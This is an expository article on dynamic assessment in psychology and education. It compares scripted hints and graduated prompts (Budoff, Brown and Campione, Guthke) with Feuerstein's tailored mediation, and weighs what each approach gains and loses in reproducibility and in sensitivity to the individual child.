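# Standardized and clinician-tailored hints in dynamic assessment

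## What dynamic assessment is and two ways of giving help

Dynamic assessment is a family of testing methods in which an examiner helps people during a test, or teaches them partway through it, and treats their response to the help as part of the result. In an ordinary, or static, test, the person works without help or feedback and gets a score at the end. The users of dynamic assessment are mostly psychologists and teachers. They work mostly with children, often those whose low scores on ordinary tests may reflect poor schooling or an unfamiliar language more than weak ability. Elliott, Resing and Beckmann (2018), in *Dynamic assessment*, call it an umbrella term, and its methods have little in common beyond help. Users disagree most about whether the test's designer should decide what help to give months in advance or the examiner should decide during the test.

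### One wrong answer, three records

Suppose a seven-year-old girl is working on a geometric analogy, a puzzle of the form "A is to B as C is to what?". Vogelaar, Sweijen and Resing (2019), in *Gifted and Average-Ability Children's Potential for Solving Analogy Items*, used such puzzles with Dutch children aged seven and eight. In a simple version, the first box holds a small hexagon and two half circles, and the second holds a large hexagon and one whole circle. The third holds a small triangle and two half ellipses. The fourth is empty, and the girl should fill it with a large triangle and one whole ellipse. Instead, she copies the second box, drawing a large hexagon and a whole circle.

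In a static test, the examiner marks the item wrong and moves on, because helping the child would, by the usual logic of such tests, introduce error into the measurement. She scores zero on the item, as would a child who saw no pattern at all or one who noticed the change of size but missed the circles.

An examiner with a script works through a list of prompts, giving one after each wrong attempt and stopping when the child succeeds. Researchers call such a series graduated prompts. The training that Vogelaar and colleagues designed had six prompts for each puzzle. Two were general, such as asking how the child solved similar tasks last time. Three were about the puzzle itself, such as asking what two of its elements have in common, and the last was a step-by-step demonstration of the answer. If the girl solves the puzzle after the fourth prompt, the examiner records "four".

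An examiner without a script might ask her what she was doing. The child explains that she thought she had to copy the shapes. (The mistake is plausible because the Dutch examiners had each child name and copy the shapes before the first test.) The examiner tells her that this is a different game, points to the first two boxes and asks what happened to the hexagon. The child redraws her answer correctly and solves the next puzzle alone. The examiner notes that the child had misunderstood the task and that her reasoning looked sound once she understood it.

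Which record is better depends on who will use it. A school that must pick twenty children out of two hundred for extra teaching can use the "four" but can do very little with the note, while the girl's own teacher would rather have the note.

### Vygotsky's two children

The usual justification for assessing what children can do with help comes from Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist of the 1920s and 1930s. In *The Problem of Teaching and Mental Development at School Age* (2017 translation), he imagines two children who both test at a mental age of seven. With leading questions, examples and demonstrations, one solves problems two years above that level and the other only six months above it. Vygotsky used the term "zone of proximal development" for the difference between what a child can do alone and what the same child can do with help. He held that children will be able to do alone tomorrow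 what they can do with help today.

Both sides of the later dispute can find support in this example. The eighteen-month difference between the two children is a measurement, and it is meaningful only if both received comparable help. Yet leading questions and demonstrations resemble conversation, and Poehner (2008), in *Dynamic Assessment*, points out that Vygotsky preferred to call the relationship "cooperation".

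### The two camps and their names

The usual names for the two ways of giving help come from the applied linguists James Lantolf and Matthew Poehner. Their *Dynamic assessment of L2 development* (2004) set out a framework for using dynamic assessment with second-language learners and sorted the help, which they call mediation, into two kinds. In interventionist assessment, the test's designers script the help in advance, and it is the same for everyone. In interactionist assessment, the examiner shapes the help to the person during the session. The labels are easy to mix up because every examiner in this field both intervenes and interacts, so "scripted" and "tailored" are plainer words for the two kinds. Milton Budoff, Jürgen Guthke, and Ann Brown and Joseph Campione built the best-known scripted procedures, and Reuven Feuerstein built the best-known tailored one. Poehner is not neutral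 between the two, and openly regards Feuerstein's approach as closer to what Vygotsky had in mind.

Dynamic testing also differs in purpose from dynamic assessment in a narrower sense of the term. According to Elliott and colleagues, people who do dynamic testing care chiefly about the test and what it reveals about reasoning, while people who do dynamic assessment care chiefly about the teaching that follows. Elliott once travelled abroad to learn from a leading researcher, who demonstrated a sophisticated set of dynamic tests. When Elliott asked how the tests could support work with children, the researcher replied that this was no concern of his. Testers more often use scripts and practitioners more often tailor their help, but there are exceptions. Guthke, for example, scripted his hints and then used the results to plan teaching. In its broad sense, "dynamic assessment" covers both kinds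 of work.

Critics of ordinary tests also chose the term "static". Poehner reports a complaint by the psychologist Snow that the terms "static" and "dynamic" make one kind of test sound better before anyone has compared them. The complaint seems fair, since nothing in the definitions implies that a score with help is more accurate than a score without it.

### When help comes, how much, and what it says

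Dynamic assessments come in two common formats, which Robert Sternberg and Elena Grigorenko nicknamed the sandwich and the cake. The sandwich, or test-teach-retest, format puts a teaching phase between two tests, with no help during either test. In the cake format, the person gets layers of help during the test itself, whenever they get an item wrong. The Dutch children's assessment combined the two formats. They took a test of twenty puzzles, then did twelve training puzzles with graduated prompts, then took a test of another twenty puzzles. This design gives two measures for each child, the improvement between the tests and the number of prompts during training, and a child can do well on one but poorly on the other.

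The format determines only when a person gets help. How much help they get and what it contains are separate choices, and a designer can fix one without fixing the other.

| Procedure | When help comes | How much | What it says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static test | Never | None | Nothing |
| Scripted lesson between two tests | After the first test | Same for everyone | Same for everyone |
| Graduated prompts | After each wrong answer | Depends on the person | Fixed for each item |
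| Hints that branch by error | After each wrong answer | Depends on the person | Depends on the error, from a prepared list |
| Tailored conversation | Examiner decides | Examiner decides | Examiner decides |

Much confusion in this field comes from treating the last two columns as the same thing. Vogelaar and colleagues describe graduated prompts as highly standardized and also open to individualization. Both descriptions are right if individualization means how far down the list of prompts a child has to go. A child who struggles hears more of the list, but never anything outside it. The more specific prompts fit the particular puzzle, but they would be the same for any child stuck on it. Graduated prompts are therefore adaptive, because the amount of help depends on the child's performance. They are not tailored, which would require the content to respond to the difficulty this particular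 child is having, as it does in contingent help.

Contingent help does not always require a human examiner. Poehner (2023), in *A bridge too far?*, describes a computerized test of Spanish grammar by Randall and Urbanski in which the learner completes a sentence with the correct form of *dormir*, "to sleep". The answer is *dormirás*, "you will sleep". After any wrong choice, the program first prompts the learner to check the answer. If the learner then picks *dormirá*, "he or she will sleep", the hints direct attention to the subject of the sentence. If the learner picks *duermirás*, a plausible form that does not exist, the hints are about *dormir* being an irregular verb. This stretches the definition of interventionist assessment a little, because learners get different hints, although the same rule selects them for everyone. The hints are still scripted, since the designers had to anticipate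 each error and guess the reason for it. A learner who chose *dormirá* for some other reason still gets the hints about the subject.

### Four things to ask of a procedure

Reliability is the consistency of scores across items or occasions. It is hard to judge in dynamic assessment because children are supposed to learn from the training, and to learn different amounts, so their ranking should change somewhat if the procedure works. Among the Dutch children who did unrelated tasks between the two tests, scores on the first and second test correlated at 0.84, where 1 would mean that the first score predicts the second perfectly. Among the trained children the correlation was 0.53, which would ordinarily mean that training made the test less reliable. Vogelaar and colleagues take the lower figure as a hint that the test picks up potential for learning. They may well be right, but the correlation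 alone cannot separate children who really learned more from children whose scores varied by chance. Hendriks, Vogelaar and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Testing in a Heterogeneous Clinical Sample*, found a similar pattern in 40 adult psychiatric patients, with a correlation of 0.61 after training, 0.88 after unaided practice and 0.80 with neither, though the differences were not statistically significant in so small a sample.

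Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts a later outcome, such as next year's reading results. Elliott and colleagues illustrate a problem with this measure using an imaginary pupil, Olivia, who is struggling at school and scores low on ordinary tests. A dynamic assessment indicates that she has a good deal of untapped potential, but her school changes nothing and her marks stay the same. The forecast failed even though the assessment may have been right about her. The predictive validity of a dynamic assessment therefore depends partly on the schools the children return to.

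Reproducibility is the degree to which another examiner, following the same procedure, would get the same result. If two examiners would each have read the girl the same prompts in the same order and written down "four", the procedure is reproducible for her. To achieve this, Vogelaar and colleagues trained their examiners extensively and held them to a strict protocol. Hendriks and colleagues instead used a computer, with recorded spoken instructions and automatic hints. The software could not reliably tell the shapes in the answer box apart, so six patients got too many hints, and the researchers had to drop the training scores from their analysis. Replacing the examiner with a computer removes one source of variation, but an examiner would have noticed when an answer was right.

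Sensitivity to the individual is the degree to which a procedure finds abilities or difficulties that its designers did not foresee. (In medicine, "sensitivity" instead means the share of true cases that a test detects.) The girl who thought she had to copy is a small example. Poehner (2008) gives another in *Prevailing Models of Dynamic Assessment*. A language teacher going around her classroom with prepared hints comes to a pair of students who need help she had not anticipated. She can set the hints aside and help them, or keep to the hints and leave that need unmet.

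### Why reproducibility and sensitivity pull apart

Most teachers would drop the scripted hints in a lesson. The choice is harder in a test, because scripted hints make results comparable. All the trained Dutch children received hints from the same lists, which allowed a comparison that thirty-six sets of conversation notes could not have. The researchers found that gifted children needed fewer puzzle-specific prompts than average-ability children, and about as many general prompts and demonstrations.

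A fixed list of prompts can misjudge children whose difficulty is not on it. The girl's six prompts need not mention copying. In the example, the fourth prompt happened to correct her, but she might easily have gone on to the full demonstration, and her record would then look just like that of a child who cannot reason by analogy. Two examiners would agree on that record, and both would be wrong about her. A designer who hears of the case can add a prompt about copying, which will help the next child who copies. But this slightly changes what the number of prompts means, so older results can no longer be directly compared with new ones. The list will also still miss some other misunderstanding that nobody has thought of yet.

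Free help has the opposite weakness, because the result depends on the examiner as well as the child. The examiner who asked the girl what she was doing found the problem in a minute. Another examiner might not have asked, or might have pointed at the hexagon in a way that gave the answer away. Budoff objected to tailored procedures because it is hard to separate what the tester contributed from what the student understands. Poehner answers that this objection assumes the ability exists inside the child and the examiner contaminates it, whereas for Vygotsky abilities develop through interaction with other people. He adds that it may even be unethical for an examiner whose aim is development to hold back help that would probably work.

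This argument is a persuasive defence of tailored help for teaching, but it is much less persuasive when a school has to choose twenty children out of two hundred. One child may get a gifted examiner and the next a tired one, a difference that has nothing to do with the children, whatever one believes about the origin of abilities. Examiners can reduce this problem by recording the whole session so that colleagues can judge both the amount and the quality of the help. But that takes time, and the colleagues have to agree in their judgements.

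In principle, researchers who use scripted hints have a simpler way to support their claims, because anyone can repeat a study with the same script. Poehner (2008) accepted the criticism that these researchers had not done enough replication. Researchers who tailor their hints mostly did not attempt replication and relied on a growing number of detailed case studies.

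## Fixed scripts: training between two tests and graduated prompts

Milton Budoff, an American psychologist, began the first research on dynamic assessment outside the Soviet Union in the 1960s. Many of the children he worked with were poor and were in special classes because of low IQ scores. He suspected that some of them did badly because nobody had shown them how to approach the kind of problem on the test. So he gave them a test, had someone show them how to approach the problems, and then gave them the test again.

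Poehner considers Budoff's method the closest of all to ordinary testing. Budoff used well-established tests, such as Kohs blocks, in which a child copies printed designs with coloured blocks, and Raven's matrices, in which a child picks the piece missing from a pattern. Between the first and second test, every child got the same scripted lesson. Coaching for university entrance exams works in much the same way, and Poehner asks whether Budoff's method should be called "dynamic" at all. He decides that it should, because Budoff used the gain in score to judge how well the child could learn, whereas a coach's aim is to raise the score.

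### One lesson for everyone

Budoff, Gimon and Corman (1974), in *Learning Potential Measurement with Spanish-Speaking Youth as an Alternative to IQ Tests*, describe how this worked with 188 pupils aged six to fourteen in two Massachusetts school districts. Nearly all the pupils or their families had moved from Puerto Rico. Their average IQ was about 86 on nonverbal tasks, about 77 on Spanish vocabulary and about 50 on English vocabulary. A school that tested them only in English could easily have taken most of them for severely disabled.

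The Raven procedure took three consecutive days. On the first day, the pupils took the test in groups, with instructions in Spanish. On the second they had a 45-minute lesson, and on the third they took the test again. In the lesson, a trainer projected practice problems onto a blackboard while the pupils worked through a booklet. None of the problems came from the test. The first used familiar pictures, such as an American flag with a piece missing, and later ones used geometric shapes like those in the test.

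The pupils had to draw the missing piece before they looked at the six possible answers. The researchers added this step while developing the lesson. In some problems two features changed at once, and children could usually work out either one but often forgot the first while looking for the second. After they began drawing each feature as they found it, many could soon do such problems in their heads. The trainer also called on individual pupils to give an answer and a reason, and then showed a slide with the solution.

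The pupils also took a second test, in which they had to continue rows of pictures. For this test, the trainer taught them to turn each feature into a "tune", such as "large, large, small", and to sing it along the row until they reached the gap. They then crossed out the answers that did not fit and repeated this with the next feature until one answer remained.

Scores on the Raven test rose a good deal for such a short lesson. Pupils in the first three grades went from an average of 17.2 to 22.1, which moved them from the 25th percentile for their age to the 67th. Older pupils, who took a longer version, went from 30.1 to 35.4, or from the 22nd percentile to the 43rd. (When the same researchers summarized the study two years later, they gave the 67th percentile as the average for all 188 pupils, but it applies only to the younger ones.)

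It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from the lesson, because no comparison group took the test twice without it, and the pupils saw the same problems again after only two days. The percentiles also slightly overstate how well the pupils did, because the norms come from children who took the test once, without a lesson. Budoff and his colleagues also report that many low-income children reached the average of middle-class children after training. This finding needs similar caution, because that average was the middle-class children's score before training. The middle-class children improved too, and on average they stayed ahead.

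Budoff's script kept the test, practice problems, explanations, language and time the same for everyone. The lessons still varied, because the trainer called on only some pupils, and what those pupils said aloud must have differed from one class to the next. More importantly, the same lesson does not help everyone equally. A pupil who still could not follow two features at once after drawing them got no further help, because the lesson moved on. If that pupil's score stayed the same, the pupil might have been unable to learn the method or might have needed a different explanation. The second test cannot distinguish these cases, and Poehner notes that Budoff's group never investigated how the gains depended on the kind of teaching.

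### High scorers, gainers and nongainers

Budoff sorted children into three groups. High scorers did well on the first test, gainers improved after the training, and nongainers did poorly both times. The difference between the last two groups was new information for a school that had put all its low scorers in one special class. Budoff, Corman and Gimon (1976), in *An Educational Test of Learning Potential Assessment with Spanish-Speaking Youth*, recall an earlier study in which special-class pupils who had gained from the training also learned more from a practical course on electricity than those who had not gained. But Budoff's procedure ended with the report to the school and included no teaching plan for either group.

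Sorting people into three groups requires choosing two cut-offs. Kittipongpisal (2013), in *Learning proficiency in schizophrenic patients*, grouped psychiatric patients in a similar way after they took a card-sorting test three times. Patients who scored above 43 on the first attempt were "achievers". Of the rest, those who improved by more than 15 points between the first and third attempts were "learners", and the others were "non-learners". A patient who gained 15 points and one who gained 16 were therefore in different groups, although one lucky card could account for the difference. Kittipongpisal then sensibly used the patients' data to calculate a more suitable cut-off, but some patients will always be close to any cut-off.

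Chance also affects who counts as a gainer, because a child who has a bad day on the first test will probably do better on the second even if the lesson was useless. A child who starts near the top of the test has little room to improve. Budoff and his colleagues saw this with the picture rows, where children over nine tended to score near the maximum, so the older pupils' average gain was smaller.

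The sorting is nevertheless easy to reproduce, because two people using the same scores and cut-offs will put every child in the same group. It is harder to tell whether a child would land in the same group after repeating the whole procedure a month later.

### Measuring the help

Budoff's method shows who improved after a fixed amount of help. Ann Brown and Joseph Campione, two American psychologists, instead measured how much help each child needed to reach a fixed level. Their examiners gave graduated prompts, the last of which was the answer, until the child could solve that type of problem alone. The child's score was the number of hints this took, and fewer hints meant more efficient learning.

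They then tested how far the child could carry the new skill. Suppose a child has learned to continue a series that skips a letter (A C E G) and one that repeats each letter (A A B B). A "near transfer" problem combines these rules, as in A A C C E E. A "far transfer" problem needs a related rule that the child has not met, such as going backwards through the alphabet. "Very far transfer" problems are more complex still. The examiner gives hints on all of these problems too, so each child has one measure of how quickly they learned and another of how far they could extend what they learned. Some children learn a rule after two hints but cannot apply it when the problem changes. Budoff's second test would not have shown this, because it repeated the first.

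Poehner likes the transfer problems but objects to counting hints. He borrows a comparison in which the number of hints measures how fast a train reaches a station on existing track. He argues that Vygotsky was more interested in helping the person lay new track. The comparison describes the method fairly, and the complaint is reasonable from someone who wants to teach. But how fast children reach the same goal is close to what a school wants to know when it compares many of them.

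Vogelaar and colleagues measured both the gain and the hints in a study of 74 Dutch seven- and eight-year-olds. Of these children, 31 were gifted, defined as scoring in the top tenth on Raven's matrices, and 43 were of average ability. The researchers paired children with equal Raven scores and assigned them at random, 36 to the training and 38 to mazes and dot-to-dot pictures. The trained children improved more, so practice alone cannot explain their improvement.

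The gifted children scored higher on both tests, but they improved by about as much as the others. A procedure like Budoff's, which measures gains, would have found no difference in how well the two groups learned. The gifted children did need fewer hints, however. This is only modest evidence for counting hints, because just 14 of the trained children were gifted, and two earlier studies of children of about this age had found no difference in the number of hints. The evidence is also somewhat circular, since the researchers had defined giftedness by a test of visual patterns, and the hints were for puzzles of much the same kind.

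### A Leipzig item, hint by hint

Jürgen Guthke and his colleagues at Leipzig University developed a family of tests with built-in hints. In early versions, the examiner asked a person who had made a mistake to think again, and gave the solution if that failed. Later versions have five steps. Poehner illustrates them with an item from a language aptitude test, in which pictures of shapes appear next to phrases in an invented language.

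| Row | Picture | Phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A circle | blo |
| 2 | A square | ski |
| 3 | A square and a triangle, side by side | ski gadu la |
| 4 | A square and a triangle, one above the other | ski gadu vep |
| 5 | A triangle and a square, side by side | ? |

Row 2 shows that *ski* means square. Rows 3 and 4 contain the same two shapes, and only the last word changes, so *gadu* must mean triangle, and *la* and *vep* must describe how the shapes are arranged. In row 5 the triangle comes first, so the answer is *gadu ski la*.

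After a first wrong answer, the examiner says that it is wrong and asks the person to think about it again, without giving any information about the puzzle. After a second wrong answer, the examiner asks which rows are most relevant to the unfinished one. If the person needs a third hint, the examiner says that these are rows 3 and 4. In the fourth, the examiner tells the person to compare those two rows and to look at differences in the positions of both the shapes and the words. If that fails as well, the examiner gives the answer and explains what each word means and why *la* comes last. These five steps stay the same as the items get harder.

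Two hypothetical children, Mara and Jonas, take a test of ten such items. Each solves four without help, so a static test would give both a score of four. On the item above, both first answer *ski gadu la*, which copies row 3. Mara needs one hint. When the examiner asks her to think again, she notices that the shapes have changed places and swaps the first two words. Jonas tries *ski la gadu*, then *gadu la ski*. Once he knows that rows 3 and 4 matter, he tries *gadu ski vep*, and he gets the item right only after the fourth hint. On the six items that each child missed, Mara needs 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 and 2 hints, a total of 8, while Jonas needs 3, 4, 3, 4, 2 and 2, a total of 18.

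Guthke's score combines the number of hints with the time taken, and a separate profile records each person's errors and the kind of help that worked. Jonas's profile might show that he had trouble with word order and did well once someone told him what to compare. A teacher could work on that with him and then give him a parallel version of the test, again with hints available. Guthke and his colleagues did not expect everyone to manage alone, and they counted needing fewer and less explicit hints as development.

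Like any test of this kind, this item is vulnerable to guessing because every hint comes with another attempt. Someone who has worked out that the answer uses *ski*, *gadu* and *la* has only six possible orders to choose from. By guessing without repeating a guess, that person would be right at once one time in six, need no more than two hints half the time, and have to hear the answer only one time in six. Mara may not have understood much either, since she could have swapped the two words without knowing which of them means "square". In one variation of the test, the examiner therefore asks for the rule behind every correct answer, which exposes many lucky guesses.

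### What a hint count takes for granted

We can treat a total of 18 hints as a measurement, like 18 centimetres, only if we assume that the hints come in the right order for every child, that they are all worth the same, and that when a hint fails, it fails because of the child.

The order of the hints is easiest to doubt. Suppose a girl misreads the Leipzig item and thinks that *ski* means "triangle". A glance at row 2, where a square stands alone next to the word, would correct her mistake. But the third and fourth hints direct her to rows 3 and 4, and nothing before the final explanation tells her what *ski* means. She may well receive all five hints because of one small mistake.

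Bosma, Stevenson and Resing (2017), in *Differences in Need for Instruction*, tried to solve this problem by writing six lists of hints instead of one. They tested 120 Dutch second-graders who had scored in the lowest fifth on a national maths test, and trained half of them. The children had a wooden block with rows of holes of different depths, some rods and a measuring stick. They had to fill a row so that the tops of the rods were level, or rose or fell evenly, with as few wrong rods as possible. A single list had suited typically developing children in an earlier version, but the researchers expected children with arithmetic difficulties to get stuck in more places. They therefore wrote separate lists for failing to measure, measuring inaccurately, not planning the height, choosing the wrong rod, not organizing the rods and not going back when the rods ran out.

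The child's actions determined which list of hints the examiner used, much as the computerized test of Spanish grammar selected hints by the type of error. Bosma and colleagues distinguished four profiles of need by the number of hints children needed on each list, which a single total would have hidden. Another group of children may not fall into the same four profiles, since the researchers found them by sorting the children in their study.

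These lists also show why it is risky to treat all hints as equal. The list for a child who puts in a rod without measuring has two steps, while the list for a child who measures but then picks a rod at random has seven, the last of which is a demonstration. One failure to plan can therefore add more hints to a child's total than one failure to measure. Simply adding up the hints would make planning look like the bigger problem because the researchers wrote more hints for it.

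The same difficulty exists within a single list of hints. In the Leipzig test, the step from "think again" to "which rows matter?" is small, but the last step gives away the answer. A person who reaches that step has not solved the item, even with the help of five hints.

Suppose a third child, Petra, also solves four of the ten items alone. On the six she misses, she needs 5, 5, 5, 1, 1 and 1 hints, for a total of 18, the same as Jonas. The examiner had to give her the answer on three items and never had to give it to Jonas, so by that count Jonas looks better. But on the last three items Petra needed 3 hints and Jonas needed 8, so by that count she looks much better. She may have learned the whole system from the three explanations, or the later items may have happened to suit her. All three scoring methods are perfectly reproducible, but they give different results about who learned more.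 A psychologist who reports only the total is choosing one of these methods, perhaps without realizing it.

The assumption that failed hints reflect on the child poses the greatest risk to children, because a bad hint makes everyone who hears it look slower. Suppose fifty children reach the second hint on an item and only one of them solves it there. The other forty-nine each get an extra point on their totals for a hint that helped almost nobody. Their order relative to each other stays the same, but they all look further behind the children who needed only one hint. Test designers can record how many children solve the item after each hint and rewrite the hints that rarely help.

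Children can also get hints when their answer is correct. In Bosma and colleagues' first list, a child who puts in the correct rod without measuring gets a prompt. The examiner says that the rod is right by accident and reminds the child that measuring is allowed. This is sensible teaching, because most of these children were probably guessing. But a child who is good at judging depth by eye would get the same reminder and the same mark on the record.

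How many hints a person needs also depends on the task. *Learning Potential as a Dynamic Component of Academic Intelligence* gives results for 23 people who read English texts at two levels of the College English Test, a Chinese university exam. With prompts, their average score rose from 45 to 47 on the easier level and from 30 to 41 on the harder one. They needed less explicit prompts as the easier test went on, which suggests they were learning, but more explicit prompts as the harder test went on. Judged by the harder test alone, the same people could seem poor at learning from help. The later texts on that test may also have been more difficult, which could explain the trend.

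Hint counts can still be useful. When all the children have the same items and the same hints, a large difference, such as Mara's 8 against Jonas's 18, very likely reflects a real difference between the children. A difference of two or three hints may be due more to the list of hints than to the children.

### Scripted questions instead of scripted hints

Jerry Carlson and Karl Heinz Wiedl, a colleague of Guthke's, used a third kind of script. In their approach, called testing the limits, the examiner may give standard hints but also asks people to talk about what they are doing. Guthke's examiners asked for explanations mainly to catch guesses. Carlson and Wiedl asked for them after both right and wrong answers, because they cared more about how a person got to an answer than about whether it was correct. They asked the questions during the test itself and had no separate lesson.

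Some of the prompts only ask the person to think aloud, so that the examiner can hear where things go wrong. Others ask the person to describe the problem and explain why the chosen answer is right and the other answers are wrong. This makes the person look at the other answers, which people in a hurry often don't do. These prompts can therefore help someone solve the problem even though they contain no information about it.

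According to Poehner, research on the method has consistently found that people with low scores on ordinary tests improve more when they have to talk than people with high scores do. His explanation, drawn from Vygotsky, is that high scorers have already internalized the process and gain nothing from saying it aloud. That may be true, but the difference could also arise because high scorers have less room to improve and some low scorers were just unlucky the first time. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare low scorers who talk with similar low scorers who retake the test in silence.

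The children's explanations were also informative. Carlson and his colleagues worked mostly with underprivileged children, and concluded that many of their low scores came from a poor approach to the problems, trouble staying focused, and frustration. A child who gives up because the test is upsetting needs different help from a child who cannot see the pattern, but counting wrong answers or hints would not distinguish the two.

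An examiner using this kind of script can learn things its designers didn't anticipate, because the child can answer the scripted question freely. If a Carlson and Wiedl examiner had asked the girl who copied the second box in the analogy puzzle why her answer was correct, she would probably have said that she thought she was supposed to copy. But an examiner who keeps to the script can do little more than write this down, unless one of the standard hints deals with copying.

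Poehner says that examiners and teachers learn to give the test fairly easily, but that the richer record it produces can be hard to interpret. Two examiners can read out the same question word for word and still disagree about what a child's rambling answer means. Standard questions therefore make the testing reproducible, but not necessarily the conclusions. Carlson and Wiedl reported scores and profiles with recommendations for teaching, but did not develop their own teaching programme.

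### Doing without the two tests

Scripted procedures still take a lot of time. The Dutch children in Vogelaar and colleagues' study had five weekly one-to-one sessions, which a school psychologist with a waiting list may not be able to offer. Veerbeek and Vogelaar (2025), in *Dynamic Testing of Instructional Needs*, mention time and labour as common reasons why dynamic tests remain little used. In response, they dropped the first and second tests and kept only the training with graduated prompts.

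They tried this with 66 fourth and fifth graders, who were nearly eleven on average. They recorded the number and type of hints each pupil received. They compared these with the teachers' estimates of how much and what kind of instruction the pupil needed, and with the pupil's scores on standardized maths and reading tests. The correlations were moderate to strong. When the researchers grouped pupils by their training results, the groups also differed in the instruction they needed and in their test scores.

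This strong correlation with the teacher's opinion is encouraging for a shorter test, since the hints evidently provide some of the information that schools care about. But if the test results always matched the teacher's opinion, the school could get the same information faster by asking the teacher. The test is most useful for pupils whose results differ from the teacher's opinion, and a correlation across 66 pupils does not show whether the test or the teacher was right about them.

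Dropping the first test also removes a check on the hints. In the longer format, a pupil who needs many hints may still improve a lot by the second test, which would suggest that the pupil learns well but starts slowly or that the hints were poor. With training alone, the number of hints needed is the only result, so no other score can offset the effect of a badly ordered list or a useless prompt.

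## Tailored help: Feuerstein's Learning Potential Assessment Device

Reuven Feuerstein, an Israeli psychologist, wanted to know why a child was stuck, and saw little use in finding out how far down a list of hints the child had to go. He thought an examiner could discover the reason only by trying to get the child unstuck. In his Learning Potential Assessment Device, the examiner may therefore question, explain, demonstrate, encourage or change the task whenever it seems useful. Harth (1982), in *The Feuerstein Perspective On the Modification of Cognitive Performance*, notes that examiners have guidelines about each task but no rigid script.

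The "device" is a set of about fifteen tests and a method of giving them. Feuerstein presented it in a 1979 book and later replaced "potential" in its name with "propensity". Lebeer and János (2005) explain that "potential" could mean something determined by genes, whereas "propensity" suggests change.

### The claim that thinking can change

In his theory of structural cognitive modifiability, Feuerstein held that people of any age can change how they think, as well as add to what they know, if someone gives them the right help. In *The Learning Potential Assessment Device*, Feuerstein, Falik and Feuerstein call a change structural when it meets three conditions: a change in one part affects the whole it belongs to, the process of change itself changes (in pace or direction, for example), and the change continues by itself.

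Suppose a boy learns during a test to compare pictures before he answers. Feuerstein would call the change structural if the boy also starts comparing words in reading lessons and prices in shops, gets quicker at it and does it without reminders. If he compares only the examiner's pictures, he has learned a useful trick, but the change isn't structural.

No examiner can watch all this happen in a few hours, so the examiner looks for early signs during the session. The examiner checks whether the child keeps the new habit on similar problems, holds on to it when the situation or the child's mood changes, can adjust it to a really different problem, and can apply it widely. These signs are reasonable, but whether the change will sustain itself becomes clear only after the session.

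Feuerstein's evidence was mostly clinical. Poehner mentions one of Feuerstein's success stories, a boy labeled "mentally retarded" who eventually earned a doctorate in psychology. The case shows how badly a label can mislead, but we cannot tell from it how many children with the same label could have done as well, or how much of the boy's success came from Feuerstein's methods.

### Mediated learning experience

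Feuerstein distinguished two ways of learning. In direct learning, children deal with the world by themselves, largely by trial and error. In a mediated learning experience, another person selects, arranges and explains what the child meets. For example, a child who steps in a puddle learns directly that puddles are wet, but if her father says that it rained last night and asks what they should wear if it rains again tomorrow, he connects the puddle to the past and the future. Feuerstein thought that children who get too little mediation see each experience as separate, and so learn little on their own.

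According to Harth, Feuerstein treated genes, poverty and emotional problems as remote causes of poor thinking, and a lack of mediation as the direct cause in every case. This is hard to test, because almost any child who thinks poorly might have had too little mediation. Poehner reports that children whose difficulties are mainly biological, such as children with Down syndrome, often improve less dramatically than others. Feuerstein could reply that biology makes mediation less effective for these children, but biology would then still explain a good deal.

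In a test, the examiner takes over the father's role. Feuerstein listed eleven attributes of mediated learning and considered three of them essential.

*Intentionality and reciprocity* means the examiner deliberately tries to change how the child takes in the task, and the child responds. An explanation does not count as mediation, however clear it was, if the boy hearing it looks out of the window. The examiner might cover most of the page, point to one shape, and wait for the boy to describe it before going on.

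*Transcendence* means going beyond the problem at hand. Feuerstein and colleagues give the example of someone who describes part of a puzzle as "green and black lines". The examiner leads the person to use the words "colour" and "shape", because later puzzles will have other colours and shapes.

*Mediation of meaning* is about why things matter and how they are connected. For example, after telling a girl to look at the top row, an examiner might mediate its meaning by adding that the row shows what changes and that she can use this to work out the bottom row.

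A careful designer could write a good deal of transcendence and meaning into hints, but reciprocity is much harder to script because the examiner's next step depends on what the child has just done.

### The tests

Feuerstein borrowed many of the tests from other psychologists and adapted them. The examiner chooses which to give, so two children may take different tests.

In the Set Variations, which are puzzles like Raven's matrices, the examiner gives intensive help with a sample problem. The child then works alone on a series of problems that become harder and less like the sample. In the 16 Word Memory Test, the examiner reads out sixteen common words from four categories in jumbled order, and the child repeats as many as possible. For the first three or four rounds, the examiner only watches whether the child notices the categories, and after that helps if necessary.

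The Plateaux Test uses four plates with nine pegs each. On each plate, one peg is fixed and the others can be pulled out. The child has to find the fixed peg and remember its position. Once the child has learned all four positions, the examiner rotates the plates and asks where the fixed pegs are now. In the hardest version, the child draws the new positions on paper.

The examiner may have no script, but the child works alone at planned points in the session. This independent work gives the best evidence of what the earlier help achieved.

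Feuerstein usually did not begin with a complete test taken without help. Poehner reports that Feuerstein and his colleagues feared another failure would discourage children who had already failed many tests. They had also seen people repeat wrong answers even after being corrected, as if the mistakes had become familiar. The concern is understandable, but without a first test nobody can say exactly how much a child has improved.

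### From a wrong answer to a hypothesis

Feuerstein divided thinking into three phases: taking in information, working on it and giving an answer. For each phase he listed possible faults, which he called deficient cognitive functions. A child might look at a problem too hastily to see all of it, fail to compare things without a reminder, or work out the right answer and then blurt out another. Any of these faults can lead to the same wrong answer. Harth warns that people often blame how the child works on the information when the trouble lies in taking it in or giving the answer.

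Suppose a ten-year-old, Tomas, gets a puzzle with four boxes. The top row contains a green square and a black square. The bottom row contains a green circle and an empty box, which should hold a black circle. Tomas immediately points to a green circle among the possible answers.

Tomas may not have looked at the top row, may have looked without comparing the two squares, or may have known the answer and pointed carelessly. The examiner covers the answers and asks him what is in each box. He names every colour and shape correctly, so he can see the details he needs. When the examiner asks what happens along the top row, he says that green turns into black, and adds that the circle should be black too.

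The examiner now suspects that Tomas can reason well but answers before comparing anything. To test this, the examiner gives him a new puzzle, covers the answers again and says nothing. If Tomas solves it, a short delay may be all he needs. If he makes the same kind of mistake, the examiner can go back to asking him what changes. Later, the examiner leaves the answers uncovered to see whether Tomas stops to compare without help.

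The examiner can also change the task. Feuerstein listed seven features of tasks, including how familiar the content is, how complex the task is, and whether it uses pictures, words or numbers. If Tomas failed a puzzle with shapes but solved a similar one in words, the examiner would have good grounds to doubt that poor reasoning caused the failure.

All this resembles an experiment on one child, and like most experiments it works best when the examiner changes one thing at a time. But Feuerstein also wanted examiners to be lively and involved. He and his colleagues describe an examiner who constantly asks questions, makes remarks, gives explanations, sums up and warns of difficulties ahead. This probably helps an anxious child a lot, but it also makes it hard to tell which remarks made the difference.

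### A girl with attention problems

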